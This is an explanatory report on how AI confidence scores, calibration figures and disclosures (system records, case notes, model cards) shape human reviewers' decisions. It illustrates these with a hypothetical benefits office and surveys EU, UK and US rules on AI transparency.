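When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's assessment clearly helped, and a signal with three levels worked as well as the exact probability. Threshold routing, in which the AI decides the cases on which it is confident and people decide the rest, worked better still. Uncertain assessments contain little that a person can use, so showing them to people under this routing added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance.

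People fell short because they trusted their own judgment too much. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute almost all of the shortfall to this overconfidence and very little to distrust of the AI, although that analysis was not preregistered and depends on a model of how people combine evidence. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI was completely uncertain, but this reduced their accuracy only modestly.

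This looks like the reverse of the film experiment, in which people gave up their own doubts almost completely. The difference may be that few people remember the colour of a uniform in a film, whereas the fact-checkers could search for evidence, which they then trusted too much. Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their first puzzle experiment, where the odds that a person adopted a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of their initial confidence on a five-point scale. A reviewer may therefore rely too much on AI for unfamiliar claims and too little for familiar ones.

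The benefits office shouldn't copy the cut-offs of 0.33 and 0.69. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated the AI on the same collection of statements they used in the experiment, so its probabilities were probably more reliable than an office can expect on new cases. Their measure also treats all errors as equally bad. AI has improved since 2024, and Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best design would still have people check some statements, but far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation. That estimate involved no new participants, and checking general facts is easier for an AI model than deciding a claim that depends on a missing payslip.

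Trained officers may also respond differently from the public. Unlike the participants in the 2020 experiment, they have a better chance of being right where the AI is weak. But training doesn't guarantee they will read a score correctly. Cao and colleagues cite research in which doctors, like patients and journalists, misunderstood health statistics.

The office can test how scores affect its officers by giving them files with known outcomes and measuring their accuracy at each score, with and without the score on the screen. Of the 100 handwritten claims scored 0.90, the system gets 66 right. Suppose officers who don't see the score decide 95 of them correctly. If seeing 0.90 leads them to accept 15 more of the wrong recommendations, they decide only 80 correctly, and showing the score has removed about half the benefit of having a person check.

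## What should a disclosure contain?

A disclosure is the information on methodology, data coverage and known limitations that people receive about an AI output they have to use. Almost any fact about a system could go into one, so a sensible rule is to include only facts that could change what a reviewer does, such as accepting a recommendation, checking the whole file, opening one particular page or ignoring the score. The size of the training set would rarely affect these decisions, but a reviewer might handle every handwritten claim scored 0.90 differently after learning that the benefits system is right on only 66% of them.

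The manager who buys the system and sets its threshold needs a full account of how it performed, which needs updating only when something changes. An officer reviewing one claim needs to know what matters about that claim. It therefore makes sense to write two documents: a system record, which the office keeps for each version of the system, and a case note of a few lines, which appears beside each output.

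The split also answers the objection that nobody reads long disclosures. In *What's documented in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed documentation to 42 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The documents averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. At 240 words a minute, an officer would need about 41 hours to read that much with each of 1,000 claims, but only three and a half hours to read 50-word case notes. Either document takes little time to write, and most of the benefits office's work lies in the full checks behind the figures.

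### Where the formats come from

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for the data behind AI systems. A dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, and how they collected and labelled the data. The questions are worded to discourage "yes" or "no" answers. The paper recommends that people answer them themselves rather than automate the process, because a developer who has to explain a gap in the data may decide to fix it.

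*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes a model card as a one- to two-page document that discloses a trained model's intended uses, the conditions that may affect its performance, test results for separate groups, and known gaps.

TRIPOD is a medical checklist for reporting studies of models that predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced the 2015 version with 27 items that apply to both conventional statistics and machine learning. They warn that poor reporting can hide flaws that would harm patients if a hospital used the model. A separate 13-item checklist covers the abstracts of such studies, so medicine also has different reporting requirements for full and short accounts.

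For public bodies, Yorke proposes a short assurance record with these entries:

- the intended use, and why errors or variation matter for it
- the tested version and configuration
- the cases in the test and those left out
- the overall results, together with changes in individual labels, errors that the configurations share, and changes in the conclusions
- the rule that sends outputs to a reviewer, the person responsible for the assessment, and the events that should trigger further action
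- any properties that nobody has tested.

This comes closest to what a reviewing office needs because it includes the review rule, though Yorke hasn't tested whether such a record improves decisions. All four formats describe a model, a dataset or a set of tests rather than the single output in front of a reviewer, so an office has to add the case note itself.

### Methodology

A system record should first state which event the score refers to, because this determines which questions the reviewer still has to answer. In their example card for a smile-detection model, Mitchell and colleagues warn against using the model to detect emotion, since the people who labelled the photographs judged only how the faces looked. In the benefits office, a score of 0.90 refers to the chance that a recommendation matches a full check of the file. If a full check doesn't establish whether payslips are genuine,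 the score should not reassure an officer who suspects a forgery.

A disclosure should say where the reference answers came from, because accuracy is measured against them. Laya, a small model that Nandakishore tested against another AI model's answers, has a reported accuracy of about 77%. When that other model answered again, it matched its earlier answers only 73.5% of the time, and it had missed at least one duplicate invoice. An accounts clerk who knows this won't assume that Laya handles 77% of invoices correctly, and will keep checking for duplicates.

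The record also needs to explain how the software extracts the score. If the software takes the score before the model gives its final answer, as may have happened in Yorke's step-by-step configuration, a manager should not use that score to choose files for review.

Version and settings determine whether the test results still apply. Yorke ran the unchanged repeats about five months after the main experiment, using a general model name that a supplier can redirect to a newer version, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the configurations from any changes in the model. An office can avoid this problem by requesting a fixed, dated version and storing its identifier with every output. If that identifier differs from the one in the system record, the officer knows that the test results are for another version.

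A description of the test cases helps reviewers judge whether their own case resembles them. Collins and colleagues want the test cases to represent the people staff will use the model on, with nobody appearing in both the training and the test data. Listing the excluded cases is just as important. For example, an office might leave out claims on which the benefits system gave no recommendation. If an officer resubmits such a claim and then gets a recommendation, the test results don't cover it, so the officer should check the file fully.

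Suppliers can also mislead by choosing which results to publish. Suppose a system is right on 90% of claims in each of 20 groups, and the supplier tests 100 claims per group. By chance alone, the best group will typically score about 95% and the worst about 84%, and the supplier could publish either figure. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card depends on the integrity of its author, and Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet isn't proof of what a dataset contains.

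An office can guard against selective reporting by setting the list of groups before the test and keeping the result for every case, so that others can recalculate the figures. Nandakishore did this for Laya, publishing 2,000 individual results, while the supplier's model card had none. He reproduced the supplier's accuracy figure but not another of its headline measures.

A disclosure should say whether the scores are too high or too low, as well as by how much. Laya's supplier tells users to treat the scores as uncalibrated, which is honest, but presents the risk as overconfidence. Nandakishore found that the scores were underconfident, averaging 21 percentage points below the accuracy. An office that believed the supplier might raise its threshold and send even more good outputs for human review. The supplier's temperature settings, from 1.25 to 1.98, made the scores less confident, but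 the best single temperature was 0.47, which makes them more confident.

The record should also list the cases used to make any correction to the scores. When Nandakishore refitted the temperatures of his retrained copy on cases from its training data, the ECE on new cases rose from 0.024 to 0.087. In a test like Laya's, the margins of error should be based on the 400 independent cases, not the 2,000 decisions. Otherwise a manager who sets a threshold will be too sure that it meets the target.

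An unchanged system can give different answers to the same input. In Yorke's five identical runs, 65 of 1,200 parliamentary questions (5.4%) received more than one label, although Yorke had chosen the setting meant to minimise random variation. If a second run changes the recommendation on a benefit claim, the officer should treat the claim as undecided and check it rather than keep the newer answer. Changing the configuration may also change an analyst's conclusion. In three of Yorke's configurations, the two most common topics swapped places, so an analyst who reports which topic came first should add that the ranking depends on the configuration.

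### Data coverage

Gebru and colleagues' questions about datasets work well for the office's test claims. The record should state whether the claims are a sample, what larger group they come from, and how anyone checked that they represent it. It should list any information missing from individual claims and give the reason. It should also give both the date of the events and the date of collection, because claims that an office takes from its archive in 2026 may date from 2023. An officer who knows this can check any recommendation that depends on a rule introduced since 2023.

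Counts and error rates by group have the most direct effect on which files officers check. Mitchell and colleagues recommend also giving results for combinations of groups, citing a 1976 lawsuit over whether General Motors discriminated against Black women. The judges noted that the company hired many women and many Black people. But the women hired as secretaries were white and the Black people hired for factory jobs were men, so the separate totals hid the problem. Separate totals for handwritten and self-employed claims could likewise hide a problem with claims that are both. Where a combination has very few test cases, the record should give their number without a percentage, so that officers don't rely on a rate based on three claims.

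Error rates by category can also show an analyst which totals to distrust. Yorke's sample included 60 questions that human coders had labeled public lands. The eight configurations gave these questions 480 labels. Of these, 440 disagreed with the coders, and 43% of those 440 were international affairs. An analyst who counted the model's labels without knowing these figures would conclude that Parliament paid less attention to public lands than the human coding shows. An analyst who knew them could have someone recode those questions, or find out whether the coders and the model understood the topic differently.

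Suppliers may refuse to describe their training data because it is a trade secret. Mitchell and colleagues accept this and ask only for basic facts, such as how the groups are distributed in the data. In their example card for Perspective API's toxicity model, which rates online comments, they label the training data proprietary but still disclose that it includes comments from Wikipedia and the New York Times, and they define "toxic". A reviewer depends far more on test results than on training data. Trade secrecy is a poor excuse for omitting error rates, because an office can measure them itself by running its own past claims through the system.

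The case note covers the evidence behind a single output. For the analyst who asked about pesticide bans, it might read "This search covered English-language sources up to June. It did not cover sources in other languages." An analyst who needs a worldwide answer would then search further, however high the score. For benefit claims, the note should list the pages that the software failed to read, so the officer can open those first. This list should come from the software's log, because a language model asked which pages it read could easily produce a plausible list that is wrong.

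### Known limitations

A limitation helps reviewers only if they can recognise when it applies and know what to do about it. "Handwritten form: check the whole file" meets both conditions, but "The system may perform less well on some documents" meets neither. *AI Data Development* (2025) proposes a documentation score that gives a dataset 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. A vague warning, however, may help a reviewer no more than a missing one, because the same sentence appears on every file.

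Reviewers should respond differently to measured failures and untested conditions. The card for the smile detector lists age, gender, race, skin type, camera and lighting as factors that could affect the results. It gives error rates only for age and gender, because no public set of smile photographs had labels for the others. When the model detects a smile on an older man, the card shows that it is wrong more often than for other groups, and a reviewer can use that measured rate to decide whether to look again. The card gives no rate for poor lighting, and the overall accuracy is not a safe substitute. In the benefits office, an officer who meets an untested kind of claim should check it fully and record the outcome, which can then serve as the first test case of that kind.

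Limitations go out of date, sometimes because developers fix them. The card for the toxicity model shows that the first version was poor at separating toxic from harmless comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and that a later version did much better. A moderator with the old card would waste time double-checking comments that the new version handles well. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that every release needs an updated card. Collins and colleagues go further, writing that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

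The benefits office can guard against outdated figures by listing in the record the changes that invalidate them, such as a new model version, prompt, application form or benefit rule. After any such change, the software should replace the percentage in the case note with "not yet tested" until the office has new results. Officers would then know to check files themselves.

A list of weaknesses could also help people cheat. If claimants learn that typed claims with a high score pass without a full check, fraudsters will type theirs to avoid one. That is a reason to share the exact routing rule only with staff and auditors, but officers still need to know the weaknesses so they can look out for errors. Checking a random sample of the passed claims adds some protection, since nobody can predict which ones officers will open. Documentation can also support security. *Expanding ML-Documentation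 Standards For Better Security* (2025) finds that datasheets already cover some of the security-relevant information about a dataset, and proposes adding only a few questions.

### Likelihood and the strength of its basis

A figure of 90% can come from 500 tested claims or from ten, and readers can't tell which from the figure alone. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists face the same problem, and both professions have rules for stating how likely something is separately from how good the evidence is.

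US intelligence agencies follow a directive known as ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, is the text of that directive. Analysts must express likelihood in one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
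| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

"Confidence" here describes the basis for a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. In these terms, an AI system's "confidence score" of 0.90 is a likelihood ("very likely") rather than a level of confidence, and an analyst might have low confidence in it.

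ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A hurried reader could take "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" to mean that an attack is extremely unlikely. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) reports that questions from senior readers revealed confusion when assessments combined the two. ICD 203 also requires analysts to explain gaps in their information and, where appropriate, to identify evidence that would change the judgment. Identifying such evidence would improve a case note, because it gives the reviewer something specific to look for.

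The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has a similar system. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives report authors two measures, confidence and likelihood. They express confidence in words, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement. They express likelihood as a probability. They must also support each key finding with a traceable account in the underlying chapter, much as a system record supports a case note.

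*Confident, likely, or both* cites criticism that authors applied these scales inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report and that the distinctions between them remain unclear. According to Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, readers assign a wide range of figures to terms such as "likely" when the text gives no numbers. A case note should therefore give the number of tested cases instead of a word such as "weak", or at least next to it.

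A disclosure should give the basis for a confidence score as well as the number. In principle, a properly adjusted probability would already allow for weak evidence, but AI scores rarely include that adjustment. If the benefits system was right on all ten self-employed claims in its test, that result is still compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The basis also affects what the reviewer does next. If a recommendation is doubtful because the evidence is thin, one missing document may settle the matter. If the system had all the documents and still often gets such claims wrong, the officer has to work through the file independently.

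### The benefits office's system record

The table shows what the office could write. It uses the figures from earlier sections and adds some invented details.

| Entry | Benefits system |
| --- | --- |
| Event scored | The recommendation matches the decision after a full check of the file. A full check doesn't establish whether documents are genuine. |
| Score | The model's probability for the recommended decision, from its final answer. Three possible values, no correction. |
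| Version | Model 4.2 with prompt 7 |
| Test cases | 1,000 claims drawn at random from January to March 2026. Left out: 150 claims with no recommendation. |
| Reference answers | Officers who had not seen the recommendation |
| Right at each score | 0.90: 90% of 500 claims (±2.6 points). 0.70: 60% of 300 (±5.5). 0.55: 50% of 200 (±6.9). |
| Direction of error | Overconfident by 4 points overall and by 10 points at 0.70 |
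| Repeat runs | Five identical runs gave more than one recommendation on 30 of the 1,000 claims. |
| Groups at 0.90 | Typed: 96% of 400 claims (±2 points). Handwritten: 66% of 100 (±9). Self-employed: all 10 right, too few for a rate. |
| Never tested | Files with unread pages, and documents in languages other than English |
| Figures lapse if | The model, prompt, application form or benefit rules change |
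| Full check | Every claim scored below 0.90, every handwritten or self-employed claim, every file with an untested feature, and a random sample of the rest |
| Responsible | The head of claims review, who repeats the test every six months |

A manager can see from this table why a threshold of 0.90 isn't enough by itself. An auditor can see which parts of the review rule come from measured failures and which from a lack of tests. The rule for self-employed claims, for example, is a precaution, and the office could drop it after enough error-free checks.

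### Two notes on one handwritten file

Suppose a handwritten claim arrives. The system recommends "grant" with a score of 0.90, and it couldn't read three pages of the bank statement. A vague disclosure might look like this:

> Recommendation: grant. 90% confident. AI-generated content may be inaccurate.

A case note drawn from the system record would be longer, but still only about 50 words:

> The system recommends granting this claim. The form is handwritten, and in tests the system's recommendation was right for 66 of 100 handwritten claims at this score. The tests ran from January to March 2026 on the same version of the system and included only complete files. In this file, the system did not read pages 5–7 of the bank statement, and wages listed there could change the result. The reviewer should check the whole file, starting with those pages.

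The note contains no technical terms. It describes what the system read, what it recommends and how it performed. *EUCA* (Jin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) lists all three among the forms of explanation that people can understand without technical knowledge. The note also leaves out the raw score of 0.90. The officer has no use for it once the figure for handwritten claims at that score is available, and in Behzad and colleagues' experiment, high scores made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions.

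An officer with the vague version will assume a one in ten chance of error. Using the figures from the section on thresholds, a wrong decision is as bad as 20 checks, and officers get 5% of their own checks wrong. Accepting the recommendation has an expected loss of 0.10 × 20 = 2 checks. Checking the file also has an expected loss of 2 checks, one for the check itself and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for the officer's own mistakes. The officer has no reason to prefer either, and the warning about inaccuracy doesn't help because it applies equally to every claim. With a long queue, the officer will probably accept.

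With the case note, the expected loss from accepting is 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 checks, so the officer should check the file. The true loss may be higher, because the 66% figure comes from complete files. The officer opens pages 5 to 7 first. If they show wages from a second job that put the claimant over the income limit, the officer can refuse the claim without relying on the AI's reading of the form. If they show nothing unusual, the officer still has to check the rest, because the software often misreads handwriting whether or not pages are missing.

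For a typed claim with the same score and no unread pages, the note would show 384 correct out of 400, and the officer could accept the claim and spend the time elsewhere.

Suppose the officers have time to check 100 of the 500 claims scored 0.90. With the vague disclosure, they can only choose at random, which leaves about 40 errors among the 400 unchecked claims and 5 among the checked ones, or 45 in total. If they check the 100 handwritten claims instead, 16 errors remain among the typed claims and 5 among the handwritten ones, or 21 in total.

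That calculation assumes that officers follow the note. The office could test this by giving some officers the vague version and others the case note on the same files.

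## What disclosure do laws require, and what do developers publish?

The benefits office wrote its system record by choice. Countries differ on whether the law would require such a record and what it would have to contain. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules of those covered here, but its main disclosure duties don't start until December 2027. The UK relies largely on guidance. In the United States, the federal government has proposed withdrawing a disclosure rule for AI in hospital software, and a proposed rule on AI evidence in federal courts has stalled.

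The AI Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. The benefits office is a deployer and its supplier is a provider. Yorke points out that an office may be both if it builds a tool on a purchased model.

Most of the disclosure duties apply only to high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes two groups of such systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice. Annex I covers products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. A system that recommends who gets a benefit would probably fall under Annex III, and a hospital's sepsis alert under Annex I.

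The European Commission publishes the Act online article by article. Five articles matter most for people who use or review a high-risk system's outputs, or whose cases depend on them:

- *Article 13* lists what the supplier must put in the instructions for use.
- *Article 14* requires a design that people can oversee.
- *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare.
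- *Article 26* sets the duties of the office that uses the system.
- *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions.

### What the supplier must declare

Article 13 requires instructions for use to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The table compares the required contents with the benefits office's system record.

| In the office's record | Closest item in Article 13 | Qualification in the text |
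| --- | --- | --- |
| Event the score refers to | Information that helps the office interpret the output | "where applicable" |
| Overall accuracy | Level of accuracy, with the metrics used | none |
| Poor results on handwritten forms | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy | none |
| Results for self-employed claimants | Performance for specific persons or groups | "when appropriate" |
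| Test cases | Information about the training, validation and test data | "when appropriate" |
| Share right at each score | no item by name | |

A supplier that knows its software misreads handwriting has to disclose this. Not having tested handwritten forms is a weak excuse, because anyone who sells software for reading forms can foresee that some will be handwritten. But Article 13 doesn't expressly require the supplier to measure how much such a circumstance affects accuracy. A sentence such as "accuracy may be lower on handwritten forms" might be enough, although an officer would learn far more from the 66% figure.

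The instructions also describe the system as a whole, so an officer can't learn from them that the software skipped pages 5 to 7 of one claimant's bank statement. Article 13 therefore doesn't require anything like the case note.

### Does the Act require calibration figures?

None of the five articles mentions calibration or confidence scores. Article 15 requires the supplier to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" but doesn't list them. The supplier could therefore declare that the benefits system is right on 73% of claims and leave out that recommendations scored 0.70 are right only 60% of the time.

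The Act arguably requires calibration figures indirectly. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the office to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and Article 14 requires the supplier to enable reviewers to interpret the output correctly. An officer who sees "70%" on the screen can't interpret it correctly without knowing that the true figure is 60%. The Act's introductory text also supports this reading. *Recital 74*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the passage, urges suppliers to communicate performance metrics without misleading statements, though recitals help interpret a law and don't create duties themselves.

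The legislators named accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity but not calibration, which counts against an indirect duty to disclose it. A supplier could also give honest guidance on interpretation without providing calibration figures, by telling offices to treat the score only as a ranking. The indirect duty therefore looks strongest for systems that display a percentage and weak for those that present their scores as a ranking. No authority has enforced either reading, because the relevant articles don't apply yet.

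More specific rules may follow, since Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. According to Yorke, Article 9(8) requires suppliers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A supplier could make a limit on the ECE one of these thresholds, but the provision doesn't require it.

### What reviewers, offices and claimants receive

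Article 14 is more relevant to the reviewer's problem. The supplier must deliver the system in a way that enables reviewers, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limitations, notice malfunctions, and override its outputs. Skipping pages is arguably a malfunction, so this requirement could be a basis for expecting the software to list the pages it skipped.

Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. An office can make its officers aware of it with a slide in a training course, but the article sets no test for whether they then catch more wrong recommendations.

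Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance, has a stricter rule. Two competent people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum uses if they consider a second check disproportionate. Those uses include many of the cases where a false match does the most harm.

Under Article 26, the office must follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. An office that starts scanning handwritten forms into a system designed for typed ones could fail to meet this requirement. The office must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents certain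 risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, so an office that audits its passed claims only once a year should keep them longer.

Since February 2025, Article 4 has required suppliers and offices to work on their staff's "AI literacy". The original text called for a sufficient level as far as possible. An amendment in July 2026 reduced this to supporting the development of literacy, and made clear that nobody has to guarantee a particular level. An office therefore doesn't have to establish that its officers know what a score of 0.90 means.

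Article 86 lets a claimant who is significantly harmed by a decision ask the benefits office for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The office could answer that the system recommended refusal, an officer checked the file, and the claimant's income was above the limit. The article doesn't expressly entitle the claimant to the confidence score or the error rate for similar claims. Still, a claimant who learns which income figure the office used could point out, for example, that the software misread a payslip.

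### When the duties start

In July 2026, the EU postponed most of these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were both behind schedule.

| Provision | Applies from |
| --- | --- |
| Article 4 (AI literacy) | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Article 86 (explanation) | 2 August 2026, with uncertain effect |
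| Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 13, 14, 15 and 26, for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2026. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones only three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Article 86 covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list this right among the areas in which enforcement began in August 2026. In December 2026, a claimant who asked for an explanation under Article 86 could expect the office to dispute whether the right applied.

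A supplier that lawfully sells the first copy of a system before the duties start can also keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. This exemption gives suppliers a reason to keep an old design even when a better-calibrated version is available. But under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

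The Commission could still reduce the duties for medical AI. The Omnibus lets it limit Articles 9 to 15 for some regulated products where existing product law offers equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products and duties this covers.

### The UK's records and the 37 documents

The UK has a standard form, the algorithmic transparency record, in which public bodies describe the tools they use. Yorke found that the template lets them leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models. When it is blank, readers can't look up independent tests of the model or notice when the supplier replaces it. The record still names the role responsible for the tool and describes how people can have a decision reviewed.

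A department can publish figures that help a reviewer, as well as a model's name. DWP's public descriptions of its tools, for example, give the size of the test set for condition matching and the share of message flags that were correct.

Yorke examined this template along with other official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from EU institutions, including the AI Act and the Omnibus. For each passage that stated an expectation for public bodies' use of AI, Yorke recorded whom it bound, how strongly, and the consequences of ignoring it. In both sets, organisations are expected to test and monitor AI outputs, and to have people review them when the stakes are high, but most of the details are left open.

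| Question | UK documents | EU documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses the measure and the pass mark? | The public body | The supplier |
| Should tests include repeated runs? | Guidance recommends running the same prompt several times | The Act requires consistent performance but names no measure |
| Which outputs does a person review? | Depends on the use and the uncertainty | Depends on the risk and the context |
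| What follows a failure? | Seldom specified for a failed check | Suspension in some cases, and fines that each country sets for its public bodies |

Only the EU text is binding, and it covers repeated runs in more general terms than the UK text does. An office could satisfy either text without publishing how often its system's answer changes between runs.

One UK framework offers an illustrative pass mark, under which reviewers should find more than 80% of a sample of outputs acceptable. The benefits system is right on 73% of claims, so it should fail. But if reviewers see each recommendation before they judge it and accept a third of the wrong ones, 820 of the 1,000 recommendations look acceptable and the system passes. Even with careful reviewers, the 500 claims scored 0.90 would pass if tested separately, because 90% are right, and the failures on handwritten forms would stay hidden.

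Yorke studied formal requirements, so the analysis can't show whether organisations follow them. It also left out the national guidance of EU member states, which may be stricter. Yorke used AI tools to help with the coding and checked every entry, but reports no measure of agreement with a second human coder.

### Should organisations choose their own measures?

The case for discretion starts with the range of systems the AI Act covers. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a think tank study of Articles 13 and 15, calls this broad scope a central challenge because high-risk systems use many techniques for many purposes. The people who run a task often know best which errors matter. Yorke connects this to management-based regulation, in which the law requires an organisation to have controls but lets it design them.

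A mandatory numerical limit can also make confidence scores less useful. If a law capped the ECE at 0.03, the benefits system, at 0.04, would violate it. Its supplier could comply by giving every claim the same uninformative score of 0.73.

Critics can reply that an organisation that chooses its own measure can choose one that makes its results look better. In Yorke's experiment, for example, leaving out disputed questions raised the reported accuracy, and none of the passages Yorke cites specifically addresses this practice. Outside checks are also limited, since suppliers of many Annex III systems may assess their own compliance. The documents mention training and support for public bodies but don't establish whether an office has the staff or expertise to challenge a supplier's choice of measure.

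The case for discretion is much stronger for setting pass marks than for reporting results. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting letters may be unacceptable for refusing benefits, so a single pass mark makes little sense. But a law could leave the pass mark open and still require the supplier to report the number of test cases, the exclusions and the share correct at each score. A supplier that gave every claim a score of 0.73 would then have to publish a table with one row, and any buyer could see that the score doesn't distinguish one claim from another. Yorke also accepts discretion but wants organisations to justify how they use it, and cautions that broader existing duties may already require some of the missing checks.

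### A US hospital rule on its way out

In the US, a 2023 federal rule already requires developers who supply predictive tools, including AI, with certified health software to provide "source attributes", often called a model card. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* explains that these should let hospitals see how developers built, trained and validated a tool. This information could have shown hospitals how Epic defined sepsis for its first model.

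The rule took effect at the start of 2025, according to Healthcare Dive. On 29 December, ASTP/ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme, published a proposal titled *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), which was open for comment until 27 February 2026. The proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, and one of the revisions would delete all the model card requirements. Those requirements remain in force unless the office issues a final rule that removes them, and Drummond Group advised developers not to take down existing disclosures in anticipation.

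ASTP/ONC expects the changes as a whole to reduce developers' costs. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that the office also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility for the model cards.

The experiments on reliance partly support that objection. General facts about a system mostly made people follow it more, whether it was right or wrong. But hospital managers can also use a model card to decide which tool to buy, where to set the alert threshold and what to test locally, and a study of doctors' individual decisions could easily miss those benefits. The requirement had also been in effect for only about a year when the office proposed deleting it, which left little time to demonstrate any benefit.

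### AI evidence in US federal courts

One side in a trial may offer an AI output as evidence that the other side wants to challenge. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires judges to screen expert testimony for reliability before a jury hears it. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors a judge may consider.

A party might try to avoid that screening by offering the output without an expert. The proposed Rule 707 would apply the Rule 702 standard to such evidence, as National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025) explains. If a prosecutor offered a face recognition result labelled "Match 96.03%", the judge would have to decide whether the method was reliable. The defence could ask how often matches with that score are wrong, which calibration data would show.

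The rule would not affect a judge who sees a PSA score before deciding whether to release a defendant, because the Federal Rules of Evidence generally don't apply to bail decisions.

The proposal met strong resistance. The committee that drafted it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover complex computer analysis. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (Williams, 2026) reports that the Justice Department took a similar view and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs. The American Association for Justice objected that the rule was too broad.

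In June 2026, the committee's parent body sent the proposal back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports plans for a small conference on the proposal that autumn. Even before the June decision, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

If the Bar Association and the Justice Department are right that judges can already demand proof of reliability, the delay does little harm. But without an expert witness, the defence has nobody to cross-examine about the error rate, so it relies more on the developer's written test results.

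### What developers publish

In the largest survey of published documentation, Liang and colleagues analysed the model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many of the cards included each section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
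| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. Even the cards with sections on limitations or evaluation often left out the most useful facts. Only about 30% of the limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards, discussed limits of the data. About 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards, gave results, and these results tended to be totals that could hide failures in particular groups. Among the most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model wasn't intended for production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer, but they don't help a reviewer decide which outputs to check.

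These percentages are approximate because Liang and colleagues used keywords to detect sections and software to sort sentences by topic. The figures also cover a platform where anyone can upload a model, and they predate the current generation of commercial systems.

Developers seem to benefit from writing model cards. When Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models, weekly downloads rose moderately compared with 92 similar models. People may have downloaded the models because the cards made them easier to use or because a long document looked reassuring, and download figures don't show which.

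Evidence on the calibration of recent commercial models is thin but consistent with the older pattern, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the nine public reports they reviewed. The developers clearly have the staff to run such tests, but no provision discussed above explicitly requires them to report calibration, and a poor result could put buyers off.

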